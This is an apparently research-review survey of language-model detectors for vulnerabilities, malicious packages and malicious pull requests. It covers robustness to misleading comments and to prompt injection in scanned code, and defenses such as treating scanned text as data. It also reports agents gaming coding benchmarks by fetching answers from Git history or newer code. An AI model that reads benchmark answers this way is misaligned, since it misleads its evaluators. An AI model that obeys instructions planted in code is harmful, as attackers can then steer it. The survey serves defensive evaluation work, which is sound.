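In *SecureReviewer*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write security review comments on code changes. They selected security-related comments from about 138,000 review comments on GitHub projects, using keywords and similarity to CWE descriptions, and had GPT-4o discard poor matches. GPT-4o then rewrote the remaining 4,089 comments to state the type of problem, its cause, its possible effects and a remedy. They also added 585 changes that reviewers had not commented on, as examples without a problem.

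They used LoRA to fine-tune three code models with about 7 billion weights on 4,074 of these examples. They also changed the loss so that some words count for more:

```
loss = L(all words) + 2 × L(identifiers from the changed code) + 5 × L(words naming the problem type)
```

L is the cross-entropy loss summed over the words in question. A mistake in the problem type counts six times as much as a mistake in an ordinary word, because the words naming the problem type also appear in the first term.

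In this test, the model classifies each change as one of seven types of security problem or as having no issue. The table gives F1 for this eight-way classification.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 38.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 15.6% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.2% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

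Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all the gain, and the weighted loss added one to three points. The fine-tuned models outscored much larger general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 53%.

Part of the improvement comes from learning the task's format. Untuned CodeLlama often repeated its input code instead of reviewing it. The three models' scores started far apart and ended within a point of one another, as one would expect if fine-tuning taught them the same categories. A general model has to guess how the dataset's builders distinguished, for example, "state management" from "resource management".

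The test also gives little information about false alarms. Only 38 of its 300 changes have no issue, so one mistaken flag moves the false positive rate by 2.6 percentage points. In real review, fewer than 1% of 430,000 comments concerned security defects, according to an analysis that Liu and colleagues cite. They do not mention keeping the projects used for training out of the test.

The researchers read the weakest comments and found that the model sometimes reacted to keywords. It warned about simultaneous access whenever code used a data structure called a map, but missed the real problem, such as a missing input check. It also missed flaws that depend on how another part of the program sets up an array.

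Liu and colleagues also tried adding a similar past review to the prompt. This did not consistently improve the fine-tuned models, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for the security content of its comments from 19.5 to 29.3. That was slightly above the scores of all three finished fine-tuned systems, which were small models trained on thousands of examples.

### Malicious packages

Most research on deliberate attacks tests whole packages instead of commits, because registries and security companies keep collections of malicious packages. In *MAL-LLM*, Ibiyo, Louangdy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to classify PyPI packages. The model read short descriptions of each package instead of its code. A program generated these from features such as imports and system calls, for example "import process module, import operating system module, use process module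 call". The researchers added a classification layer to the model and trained it for one pass through the data.

| Malicious packages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The rise in F1 from 0.32 to 0.97 is probably exaggerated. The precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.56 in the first row give an F1 of 0.63, not 0.32, so at least one of those three figures is wrong. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is more useful, since it missed 22% of the malicious packages while the fine-tuned model missed 5%. Looking up malware signatures, security advisories or past malicious files did not help in the experiments, and the best version that used these lookups had an F1 of 0.52.

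The fine-tuned model's task is easier on these data than it would be on a package registry. The 3,752 harmless packages came from one earlier dataset, which supplied only 93 of the malicious ones. The other 1,242 came from a collection kept by Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software. A model can score well by learning how the two collections differ, a problem Zhao and colleagues also found in vulnerability archives. The descriptions include file paths and package names, which could help the model tell the collections apart.

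Ibiyo and colleagues also had to leave out 687 of Datadog's 1,929 malicious Python packages because their program could not process them. Some of the omitted packages contained obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read to hide what it does.

Ryan and colleagues compared 13 general and code models without fine-tuning them. Their collection has 4,070 packages, 370 of them malicious, but testing every model with every prompt on all of them would have been too expensive, so the main test used a sample of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. GPT-4.1, the best model, had an average F1 of 0.99 over ten combinations of prompt and randomness setting. Eight of the ten runs were perfect, and the other two scored 0.95, which corresponds to one mistake each.

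The test made no errors, but it covered so few packages that the true error rate could still be high. At 95% confidence, finding 10 out of 10 malicious packages means the true recall could be as low as 74%, and raising no false alarms on 93 harmless ones means the false positive rate could be about 3%. At Ryan and colleagues' ratio of 73 harmless packages to one malicious one, a 3% rate would make about seven in ten alerts false. To match the malicious packages, they also chose the shortest harmless ones with at least 20 lines. None was longer than 260 lines, while half of the harmless packages in the original collection were longer than 288.

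Performance depended heavily on the model and prompt. The average F1 over all 13 models was 0.57. Adding examples to the prompt lowered it to 0.21, although examples had helped with detecting vulnerabilities.

### Why naming the malicious behaviour is harder

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models which of 47 signs of malice each malicious package contained. The signs range from running a shell command to stealing files. The F1 score, weighted by how common each sign is, was 25% for GPT-4.1 and 40% for Qwen3-Coder, the best model on this task.

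A detector needs only one convincing sign to flag a package, and the 370 malicious packages contain 2,962 signs, an average of eight each. A model that detected each sign 40% of the time, independently of the others, would miss all eight in only 0.6^8, or 1.7%, of packages. The signs in one package are not independent, but this explains how a model can flag nearly every malicious package while failing to name most of the signs in it.

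Models most often identified signs of malicious code that always look alike, such as calls that run a shell command (an average F1 of 52%) or execute text as a program (48%). They rarely identified signs that depend on purpose. For example, legitimate software often loads modules while it runs, and the models' F1 for recognising this as part of an attack was 3%. Several categories also overlap, such as the separate entries for packages that download an archive, a script, a binary file and a payload. A model that describes an attack correctly can therefore still lose marks for choosing a similar label.

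Some people who receive an alert need more than a correct flag. A correct flag is enough to justify deleting an unknown package, but a company that has already installed the package needs to know what it stole. A reviewer who rejects a colleague's commit to a trusted project also needs a sound reason.

### Scanning pull requests at Datadog

*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes Datadog's system for scanning its own pull requests, which are code changes that developers submit for review. The system prompts a general model with the diff and details such as the author, and asks whether the change is malicious. If the model classifies it as malicious, the system sends a security engineer an alert with a written explanation. This is Datadog's own account, and the company sells the scanner to customers.

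Early versions had a false positive rate above 10%. Over six months, the team brought it down to 0.03% by listing known false alarms in the prompt, excluding patterns it considered safe, and correcting the prompt after engineers had checked each alert. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. At that volume, the rates mean:

| False positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 harmless pull requests |
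|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 50 |
| 0.03% | 3 |

A security team can easily handle three alarms a week. If one real attack arrived each year, the team would check about 156 false alarms for every attack. At 15 minutes each, that would take 39 hours, which is little compared with the work of cleaning up after a backdoor.

The account gives much less evidence about how many attacks the system would miss. Lamb and colleagues report accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5% on a test set of "hundreds of PRs". Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on malicious changes and the accuracy on harmless ones. If accuracy on harmless changes is close to 100%, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% means that the system caught about 87% of the malicious ones. The two figures together would then imply that only about 5% of the test changes were malicious, or a few dozen at most. Some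 of those were simulated attacks that the team or a language model had written.

A false positive rate of 0.03% is one error in about 3,300 harmless changes, so a test on hundreds of changes is too small to measure it. The figure presumably comes from the months when the system ran on Datadog's real pull requests. It applies to Datadog's code, with exclusions tuned to the company's habits, and another company might start with a rate nearer to 10%.

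Large changes could also raise more false alarms. The system splits a long diff into pieces and flags the whole pull request if it flags any piece. If each harmless piece had a 0.03% chance of a false alarm, a harmless diff of 100 pieces would have about a 3% chance.

Datadog reports that the system caught every malicious commit connected with the known package compromises in its collection for npm, the JavaScript registry. It also caught the 2025 attack on tj-actions, a component that many projects use in their automated builds. The commit contained an encoded script that read passwords and keys from the build machine's memory and printed them to a log. Encoding a script to hide it from casual readers is itself suspicious, and the system listed the encoding among its reasons for flagging the commit.

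### How many real cases the tests contain

Fine-tuning has the most evidence behind it for fixes and the least for malicious commits.

| Kind of change | Tests of fine-tuned language models | Real cases | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | Loose and colleagues, on commits | About 11,500 fixes with CVEs | Other commits from the same datasets |
| Introduced flaws | JITFine, in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison | 1,227 later commits and 1,261 from unseen projects | Only fixes |
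| Security problems that reviewers commented on | Liu and colleagues | 262 changes in the test | 38 changes |
| Malicious packages | Ibiyo and colleagues | 1,335 packages in all | Packages from a single dataset |
| Malicious commits | None; Datadog prompts a general model | A few dozen at most, some simulated | Datadog's own pull requests |

Detectors score highest on code that is plainly malicious. Half of the malicious packages in Ryan and colleagues' collection have 36 lines or fewer, and many exist only to carry out an attack. Code that collects a user's private keys and sends them to an unfamiliar address has few innocent explanations. An attacker who has earned commit access to a large project can be subtler, for example by leaving out a length check that an honest developer might also have forgotten. That commit contains the same evidence as an accidental flaw, so the chance of catching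 it depends on how well the detector finds introduced flaws, and scores on that task are much lower.

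## Testing on input that could mislead the model

A detector is naive if something other than the program's behaviour can change its verdict. Evaluators can measure this in three ways. They can rewrite code without changing its behaviour and count the verdicts that change. They can add a comment or commit message that makes a claim the code does not support, and count how often the verdict reflects that claim. They can place an instruction in the text the model examines (prompt injection) and count how often the model follows it.

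Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the evaluator should also repeat the unaltered input and compare each count with the number of answers that change anyway. A detector that flags nothing passes the first two tests, so the results mean little without its recall and false positive rate.

### Edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested how fine-tuned detectors respond to edits. They used six small code models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, that return a score and write no text. Much larger models have since appeared, but the design is still useful because it separates resistance to one edit from resistance to edits in general. For each edit, the experiment had four steps:

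1. Train a detector on ordinary functions and score it on ordinary test functions.
2. Apply the edit to every test function and score the same detector again.
3. Apply the edit to every training function as well, train a new detector, and score it on the edited test functions.
4. Score the new detector on test functions altered by each of the other edits.

The researchers tested the models with 11 edits, such as renaming a function, reordering its parameters or removing its comments, and averaged the results over all the edits and models. The Devign dataset contains functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, and the VulDeePecker dataset contains mostly memory and resource errors.

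| Training and testing | Accuracy on Devign | F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.657 | 0.872 |
| Edit in the test functions only | 0.632 | 0.829 |
| Same edit in training and testing | 0.650 | 0.864 |
| One edit in training, a different one in testing | 0.625 | 0.813 |

The edits lowered accuracy on Devign by 0.025, which is more than a fifth of the models' lead over a program that calls every function harmless. About 54% of the functions in that dataset are labeled harmless, so such a program would score about 0.54.

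Training on an edit recovered about two-thirds of the loss when the test used the same edit. When the test used a different edit, the models did slightly worse than if they had never trained on edits. This happened with all six models on Devign and four of the six on VulDeePecker. The models had learned to ignore one edit, which did not help them with others.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm because Risse and Böhme altered every training function, which left no ordinary code in the training data. Adding altered copies to the original functions might do less harm.

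The average also doesn't show how much the drop in accuracy varied between edits. Adding white space lowered every model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and renaming lowered it by about one point or less. Edits that inserted or reordered material caused larger drops, and one of them reduced a model's accuracy by 18 points.

Later tests give conflicting results about which models are robust. In step 2, UniXcoder lost more accuracy on Devign than any other model, but *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that it lost only 0.1% on average under another set of edits, while most other code models lost more. A detector's robustness therefore depends on the edits and the data. Huang and colleagues altered only the test functions, as in step 2, and their verdict-only models lost several points of F1. Their result does not show whether training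 on edited functions would have helped.

Edits can also change how often a detector raises an alarm. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which has a language model judge extracted slices of a program, found that its detector caught more real flaws on edited PrimeVul code (higher recall), but a larger share of its alerts were false (lower precision).

### Claims that the code does not support

To measure belief in claims, an evaluator keeps the code fixed and changes only the text around it. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, define a model's susceptibility as a difference between two shares:

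```
susceptibility = share of functions flagged with reassuring text
               − share of functions flagged with alarming text
```

If a model flags 40 of 100 functions when the text is reassuring and 65 when it is alarming, the difference is −25 points. A detector that relies only on the code scores zero. Shahriar and colleagues calculate the difference separately for vulnerable and harmless functions, because fewer flags would be an improvement on harmless functions but not on vulnerable ones.

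Researchers tested eight general models in three programming languages. Susceptibility averaged 33.2% when they varied the wording of the task, 23.5% for the result of an earlier analysis, and 18.4% for the description of the author. The largest effect came from the task instructions, which a team writes itself and can keep constant.

The surrounding text changed how often the models flagged code but didn't make them better at finding flaws. Recall and the false positive rate moved by nearly the same amount, and precision hardly changed. When alarming text led a model to flag a function it had called safe, it often failed to identify the real flaw. Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, which they acknowledge may have restricted the models' reasoning.

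Thornton (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and tested eight general models on them, with and without misleading comments. The comments raised or lowered the share of flaws found by at most five percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Individual verdicts changed more often than those totals suggest. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, found 72 flaws without comments and 71 with them. But with comments it missed 12 flaws it had found without them and found 11 it had missed, so 23 of its 100 verdicts changed. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, but Thornton ran each test only once, so there is no way to tell how many. The strongest commercial models changed their verdicts much less often, and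 Claude Opus 4.6 did so on only one program.

Thornton's programs were also easy to judge. They were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and Thornton had confirmed that ordinary static analysis tools could detect every flaw. A false comment has little influence when the code is this easy to judge. Functions from real projects are harder, and Shahriar and colleagues found that flaws requiring reasoning about a program's behaviour were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as those with a recognisable pattern. All of Thornton's programs were vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms.

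A model may also treat different false claims differently. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) wrote a static analyser that produces notes on the risky operations in a function. Using 916 vulnerable-patched pairs from PrimeVul, they gave general models either true or false notes about the same operations, so any change in the verdicts came from whether the notes were true.

False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points, because they gave the models no reason to look for a flaw. False alarms about repaired functions never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Liu and Gao repeated the experiment on seven more models, and false assurances again changed verdicts more than false alarms did, by an average of 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

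None of these three experiments included a fine-tuned detector. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested two, along with two systems built on general models. It found that misleading text that left the program unchanged reversed 91% and 97% of the fine-tuned detectors' correct alerts, similar to the 96% and 100% reversed for the other two systems.

### Instructions found in the input

A detector that writes its verdict as text can follow instructions in its input. The risk is greater for an agent, because it can also use tools. A detector that returns only a score cannot carry out such instructions, although they may still shift the score.

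Fine-tuning on security data can weaken a model's resistance to prompt injection. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on a new dataset of 54,928 questions and answers about cyber security. Their scores for resisting prompt injection, where 1 is the safest, fell from 0.80–0.95 to 0.15–0.40. Llama 3.1 8B fell the furthest, from 0.95 to 0.15.

In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), the same group repeated the experiment with another testing tool. They ran 5,425 prompt-injection tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and averaged the results of five runs. They also trained a third version of each model on the same data, after using another model to reword every answer to add warnings, legal limits and defensive uses. The table gives the share of tests each version failed.

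| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning raised the failure rate at least about sevenfold in every model, but the reworded data brought it below its starting point. The content of the training data therefore matters as well as fine-tuning itself. ElZemity and colleagues write that the reworded data preserve technical ability, but the study measured only failure rates and running times.

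These results may not apply to a detector of security-relevant changes, because the training data are so different. The dataset contains step-by-step descriptions of attacks, 35% of it about malware and 25% about phishing and other deception. A model trained on it learns to answer dangerous questions rather than to label code. Many of the tests also try to make a model produce harmful material, not to mislead it with an instruction hidden in code under review.

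Fraser et al. (2025) write that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the data contain nothing harmful. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do as I do (Safely)* that training on tasks with fixed answers, which is how detectors are trained, carries different risks from training on open-ended instructions. To measure the effect on detectors, an evaluator would have to plant harmless test instructions in code and count how often a model follows them before and after it is fine-tuned to label vulnerabilities.

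Training a model to write secure code does not make it robust to altered requests. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that train a model or a small add-on to write safer code, and a third that only improves the prompt. Under altered prompts, only 3% to 17% of the resulting programs were both secure and working. Separately, between 37% and 60% of the programs that the methods' usual checks counted as secure did not work. The experiment tested writing code, not detecting insecure code.

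### Removing comments before analysis

The simplest protection is to delete comments before the model reads the code. When Risse and Böhme removed comments only from the test functions, their fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Loose and colleagues saw little change when they removed comments from diffs.

Thornton advises against removing comments from the code, because comments can help weaker models. The commercial model DeepSeek Chat found 93% of the flaws with comments and 89% after Thornton removed them. But it had also found 89% in the original programs, which had no comments, and a difference of about four programs in 100 could be chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 92% to 96% when comments were removed, and the average over four commercial models rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.2%. These differences are also uncertain, because Claude Opus 4.6 found 95%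 of the flaws in the programs that never had comments and 97% in those whose comments had been removed, although the two inputs should have been almost identical.

Deleting comments does not remove every source of misleading text. Names in the code remain, as do commit messages if the model receives them.

### Separating code from description

A team can also hide the description of a change from the model. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), hiding the text that accompanies a pull request let the reviewing model find all the relevant flaws that the text had caused it to miss.

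Hiding the commit message deprives a detector of useful evidence, since the detectors of Loose and colleagues got most of their information from these messages. But in a malicious commit, the attacker writes the message and could use it to mislead the detector.

One compromise is to run the detector twice, with and without the accompanying text, and flag the change if either run flags it. Misleading text can then cause a false alarm but can't hide a flaw that the detector finds without it. Thornton tried this with comments, and the four models found 96.1% of the flaws on average. The drawback is more false alarms. If each run has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combined rate could reach 1%, which is about 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless commits instead of 50.

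Telling the model to distrust the text takes less effort but is less reliable. Five commercial models missed 14 flaws that they had caught before misleading comments were added. When Thornton added such a warning to the prompt, that number fell to 4. The best of several wordings that Liu and Gao tried raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on their first set of functions but failed on new ones.

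*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) recommends designing systems to treat all text in scanned code as data, never as instructions. Its example is Codex Security, a scanner that drops a suspected flaw only when it finds evidence in the source code.

### Training on altered examples

Risse and Böhme also altered each training function with one edit chosen at random from nine, then tested the detector on a tenth edit that it had never seen. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on one unrelated edit, but less well than training on the edit used in the test. Some of the edits resembled one another, which probably helped, so the result may not extend to a new kind of edit.

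*LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) used a language model to write new vulnerable functions and to rewrite existing ones without removing the flaw. Training on both kinds improved the classifiers' scores, but these scores were for ordinary detection rather than misleading input. A classifier can improve at ordinary detection simply because it has more examples to learn from.

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested resistance directly and found that training on altered examples raised the rate of complete resistance only from 0.13% to 3.88%, while reducing accuracy on ordinary code. A team that uses this method should hold out at least one kind of edit for testing. Otherwise, it will measure only how well the detector has memorised the edits in its training data.

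### A second check that ignores natural language

Static analysis tools ignore claims in a program's comments unless configured to obey special markers. Thornton gave the models these tools' findings to verify. The four commercial models then found 96.9% of the flaws on average, the best result among the four protective measures tested. The tools could detect every flaw in this test, so their findings usually pointed to the right answer. Real tools miss many flaws, and the experiment included no harmless programs, so it could not show whether wrong findings cause false alarms.

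Liu and Gao's results suggest being careful about giving a language model another tool's output. True notes raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could be chance, while false assurances hurt performance considerably. A tool that wrongly reports a function as safe could therefore make the combined system worse than the model alone.

Checking each note against the code in a separate request to the model, then showing the model which notes had failed, reduced the harm from false assurances. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not reduce it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

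A simpler arrangement treats the analyser's assurances and alarms differently. The team can run the analyser separately, send its alarms to a reviewer even when the model calls the code safe, and never show the model the analyser's assurances. Misleading text then cannot suppress the analyser's alarms, but the reviewer also receives all the analyser's false alarms.

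## Comparing the specialist with a general model

A specialised detector is worth building if it catches more than a general model at the same rate of false alarms, or does the same work for less money. The evidence is mixed. VulnLLM-R, for example, beat o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its developers' own test but did worse than a small untuned model on another group's test. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

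### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both models the same information about each change. Loose and colleagues found that a fine-tuned detector loses about a quarter of its F1 without the commit message, so a model that receives messages has a large advantage over one that reads only diffs. Han and colleagues tested general models and got their best overall results from a prompt that added the commit message, the CVE number and the CWE to the diff. Their data came from PatchDB, a collection of 12,000 security patches and 23,000 other changes, which lists "NA" for a commit without a CVE. A CVE number in the prompt therefore reveals the answer, since a change that fixes no vulnerability should not have one.

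An evaluator also has to compare the two models at the same false positive rate. A prompted model that answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the evaluator can measure its false positive rate, set the specialist's threshold to flag the same share of harmless commits, and compare recall. The result is useful only if a team could accept that false positive rate.

Tools and spending can matter more than the model. Semgrep, a company that sells a code scanner, tested Claude Opus 4.8 in several set-ups on the same open-source web applications (*3.5x more true positives*, 2026). The model found 12.6% of the known flaws when given a detailed prompt on what to look for, and 43.5% when Semgrep's software first listed every endpoint (an address at which the application accepts requests) and passed them to the model one at a time. Precision was about 70% both times. A researcher who tested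 a specialised model in the second set-up and a general model in the first could mistake the threefold difference for a benefit of training. Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product built on the same model, found 12.2% at a cost of $72.55 per real flaw, against $0.62 for Semgrep's pipeline.

An agent can also use its tools to fetch the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, saw OpenAI's o3 download a newer version of the function it was supposed to fix. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 read the correct solution from a project's Git history in more than 12% of the coding benchmark runs that the company Datacurve reviewed. They could do this because the test machines held each project's full history. A test of commit review should therefore give the agent a copy of the repository that ends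 at the commit under review.

### Flaws the model may already know

General models train on public text and code, including CVE records and their patches. If such a model has memorised a test example, it can answer from memory. This problem, called contamination, gives the general model an advantage that would disappear on new code. It can also help the specialist, which starts from a general model.

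*CheckerBench* (2026) measured how often models recognise a known flaw when asked to write a static-analysis rule that detects it. On 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 named the exact CVE 10% of the time. Replacing the identifiers with others that preserved the meaning reduced this to 1%, but lowered the model's success at the task by only three percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the naming rate fell from 8% to 1% and task success fell by two points. The models had evidently memorised some of the flaws, but this added little to their scores.

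Tests of detection also find that memorization has little effect. *JavaVulBench* (2026) divides its test examples by whether the CVE was published before or after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. For Claude Sonnet 4, 59% of the examples predate the cutoff. Its F1 was 0.480 on the newer flaws and 0.444 in the main test, and the other three strong commercial models also did better on the newer flaws. The comparison used only 200 examples, so the direction of the difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that memorization raised the scores.

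*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) tested how much models' results on the CVEfixes dataset changed when the input changed slightly, and found that they changed very little. The paper interprets this as evidence of general understanding rather than memorization. But the results could also be stable because a model calls nearly every function vulnerable, and so gives the same answer after a small change.

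Contamination, where a model has trained on the test examples, can severely inflate scores when the exposure is heavy. In *RustMizan* (2026), researchers deliberately trained three models on the test examples and then altered the code in those examples. The changes lowered the models' scores for finding the vulnerable line by up to 71.2 points. But the contaminated Qwen models still did well at the simpler task of judging whether the code was vulnerable, so altering a test set does not fully correct for contamination.

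Testing only on flaws from after the model's training cutoff is safer, but the evaluator should go by the date of the commit, not the CVE. Developers often publish a fix long before its CVE, as with the flaw patched in May 2023 that had no CVE until November 2024. A model with a cutoff in early 2024 could have trained on that patch. Alternatively, the evaluator can use private code that no model has seen.

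### Six general models against a vendor's specialist

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compares a specialised detector with six general models on 150 C, Java and Python functions from VulnLLM-R's test data. The specialist, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, is an open model with 80 billion weights. Its developers trained it further on generated examples of attacks, fixes and security triage, and trained it to call code harmless when it is uncertain. All five authors have addresses at super-intel.ai, the company behind the model, and they argue that cybersecurity needs models of this kind.

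The published rates imply 78 vulnerable functions and 72 harmless ones:

| Model | Vulnerable functions found (of 78) | Harmless functions flagged (of 72) | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% | 74.9 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% | 54.9 |
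| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% | 41.0 |

The general models' false positive rates range from 10% to 50% in the abstract and from 15% to 46% in the detailed results. The specialist has the best precision (0.904) and the best F1 (0.873, against 0.833 for Codex). These F1 figures average the scores for vulnerable and harmless functions. Under the usual definition, F1 calculated from the counts is 0.87 for the specialist, 0.84 for Codex and 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

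The specialist found two more flaws than Codex and raised four fewer false alarms. With 72 harmless functions, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is about 5% to 19% for the specialist and about 9% to 25% for Codex. A different sample of 150 functions could easily reverse their order. The specialist's lead over the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash is too large for that.

Parts of the test also favour the specialist. It made no mistakes on the Java functions, but all the Java programs in VulnLLM-R's test data come from the synthetic Juliet collection. Dahiya and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off, and they do not report checking whether the CVEs behind their training data also appeared in the test. Even if the results are taken at face value, the false-positive rates are too high for scanning a project. If 1% of functions were vulnerable, about 8% of the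 specialist's flags would be correct, compared with 5% for Codex.

Dahiya and colleagues also built an Attack-LLM for penetration testing, but give no code-detection score for it. They used it in tests on five running web applications with 118 known flaws, though the main results there come from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Claude Code found 17 flaws from a plain request, 36 with a browser and security tools, and 83 with written procedures for testing each kind of flaw. In a further set-up, where ordinary software made the final decision on each flaw, replacing Claude with the company's own models gave similar counts. The largest improvement in the paper therefore came from instructions to a general model, which weakens the paper's argument that the field needs specialised models.

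### Giving a general model security rules or tools

*VulInstruct* supplies a general model with security knowledge as text, without retraining it. A language model compares the vulnerable and fixed versions of code from past patches and writes the rule that the old code broke. One patch, to the messaging library libgadu, added a check that a server's certificate matches the server's name. Without that check, anyone with a valid certificate could pose as any server. The resulting rule requires a program to verify the name whenever it makes an encrypted connection. When the system later examined the web filter e2guardian, it retrieved this rule and found the same omission.

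A second set of rules comes from flaws that attackers have repeatedly exploited in the same project or kind of software. The image program ImageMagick, for instance, has repeatedly had flaws where the code uses a length given in the file without checking it.

On PrimeVul, *VulInstruct* had a recall of 37.7%, a precision of 55.8% and an F1 of 45.0%. A fine-tuned system of several cooperating models had a slightly higher precision of 59.9% but found only 20.8% of the flaws. For both, a detection counted only if the explanation was also right, so these scores look low next to scores based on verdicts alone. *VulInstruct* classified 17.2% of vulnerable-patched pairs correctly. Li and colleagues' best fine-tuned model reached 21.1% on different pairs under a similarly strict rule, so neither approach has a clear advantage.

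Rules written as text are easy to inspect and correct, and the team can add one on the day it fixes a flaw. They may also prompt the model to use what it learned in training. The e2guardian flaw has had a CVE since 2021, so it could have been in the training data. A previously unknown flaw that the system found in production code, now CVE-2025-56538, is better evidence.

Tools are another way to specialise a general model. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o analyse a commit in steps, with one tool for examining the diff and another for retrieving the message. This agent had the lowest false positive rate of their set-ups, 14.4%, and a precision of 86.15%. For both figures to hold, at least 47% of the test commits must have been security fixes. If only 1% were, precision could not exceed 7% at the same false positive rate, even if the agent found every fix. Yildiz and colleagues' agents could search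 the repository, but they scored only a few points higher than simpler set-ups that also reasoned step by step.

### Whether small models are enough

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model available only to selected partners, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much smaller models could do a large part of this work. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

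Fort gave eight inexpensive models the vulnerable FreeBSD function, with a short explanation of where its input comes from, and asked them to assess it. The function copies up to 400 bytes of network data into a buffer with 96 bytes left, without checking the length, so up to 304 bytes spill into neighbouring memory. All eight models found the flaw, including one that uses 3.6 billion weights at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, which depends on how numbers wrap around when they become too large.

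Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test in which seven of the models examined the repaired FreeBSD function. They reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs, usually on the mistaken grounds that an attacker could supply a negative length. The program stores the length as a number that cannot be negative. GPT-OSS-120b was right about both the vulnerable and repaired versions in every run. The others mostly flagged both, as detectors had in earlier pair tests.

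Critics objected to the isolated code and hints that Fort had given the models. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a Hacker News discussion started by dominicq, a commenter called epistasis praised the work but said that the situation changes once the relevant code is isolated. In a separate thread, opened by evelinag (2026), another commenter thought that the hints in the prompts accounted for much of the models' success. Someone replied that any well-designed scanning system produces such hints before it calls the model. Fort makes a similar argument but acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would find in a full scan.

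Choosing which locations a model examines has as large an effect as the critics say. In Semgrep's test of one model, recall more than tripled when software chose the locations. Fort answers that cheap models can examine every function, so nobody has to choose. But then someone has to deal with all the false alarms. In Nie and colleagues' scan of FreeRDP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged more than half of 3,347 functions.

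AISLE's *System Over Model* later tested the idea on a whole codebase, using a simple scanner called nano-analyzer to run small models over all of FreeBSD. The scanner detected the same flaw in repeated tests and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. By AISLE's count of public records, AISLE and Anthropic each received credit for three FreeBSD CVEs in one release cycle. These results answer the objection about isolated functions, but a count of confirmed bugs doesn't measure how many false reports people had to read to find them.

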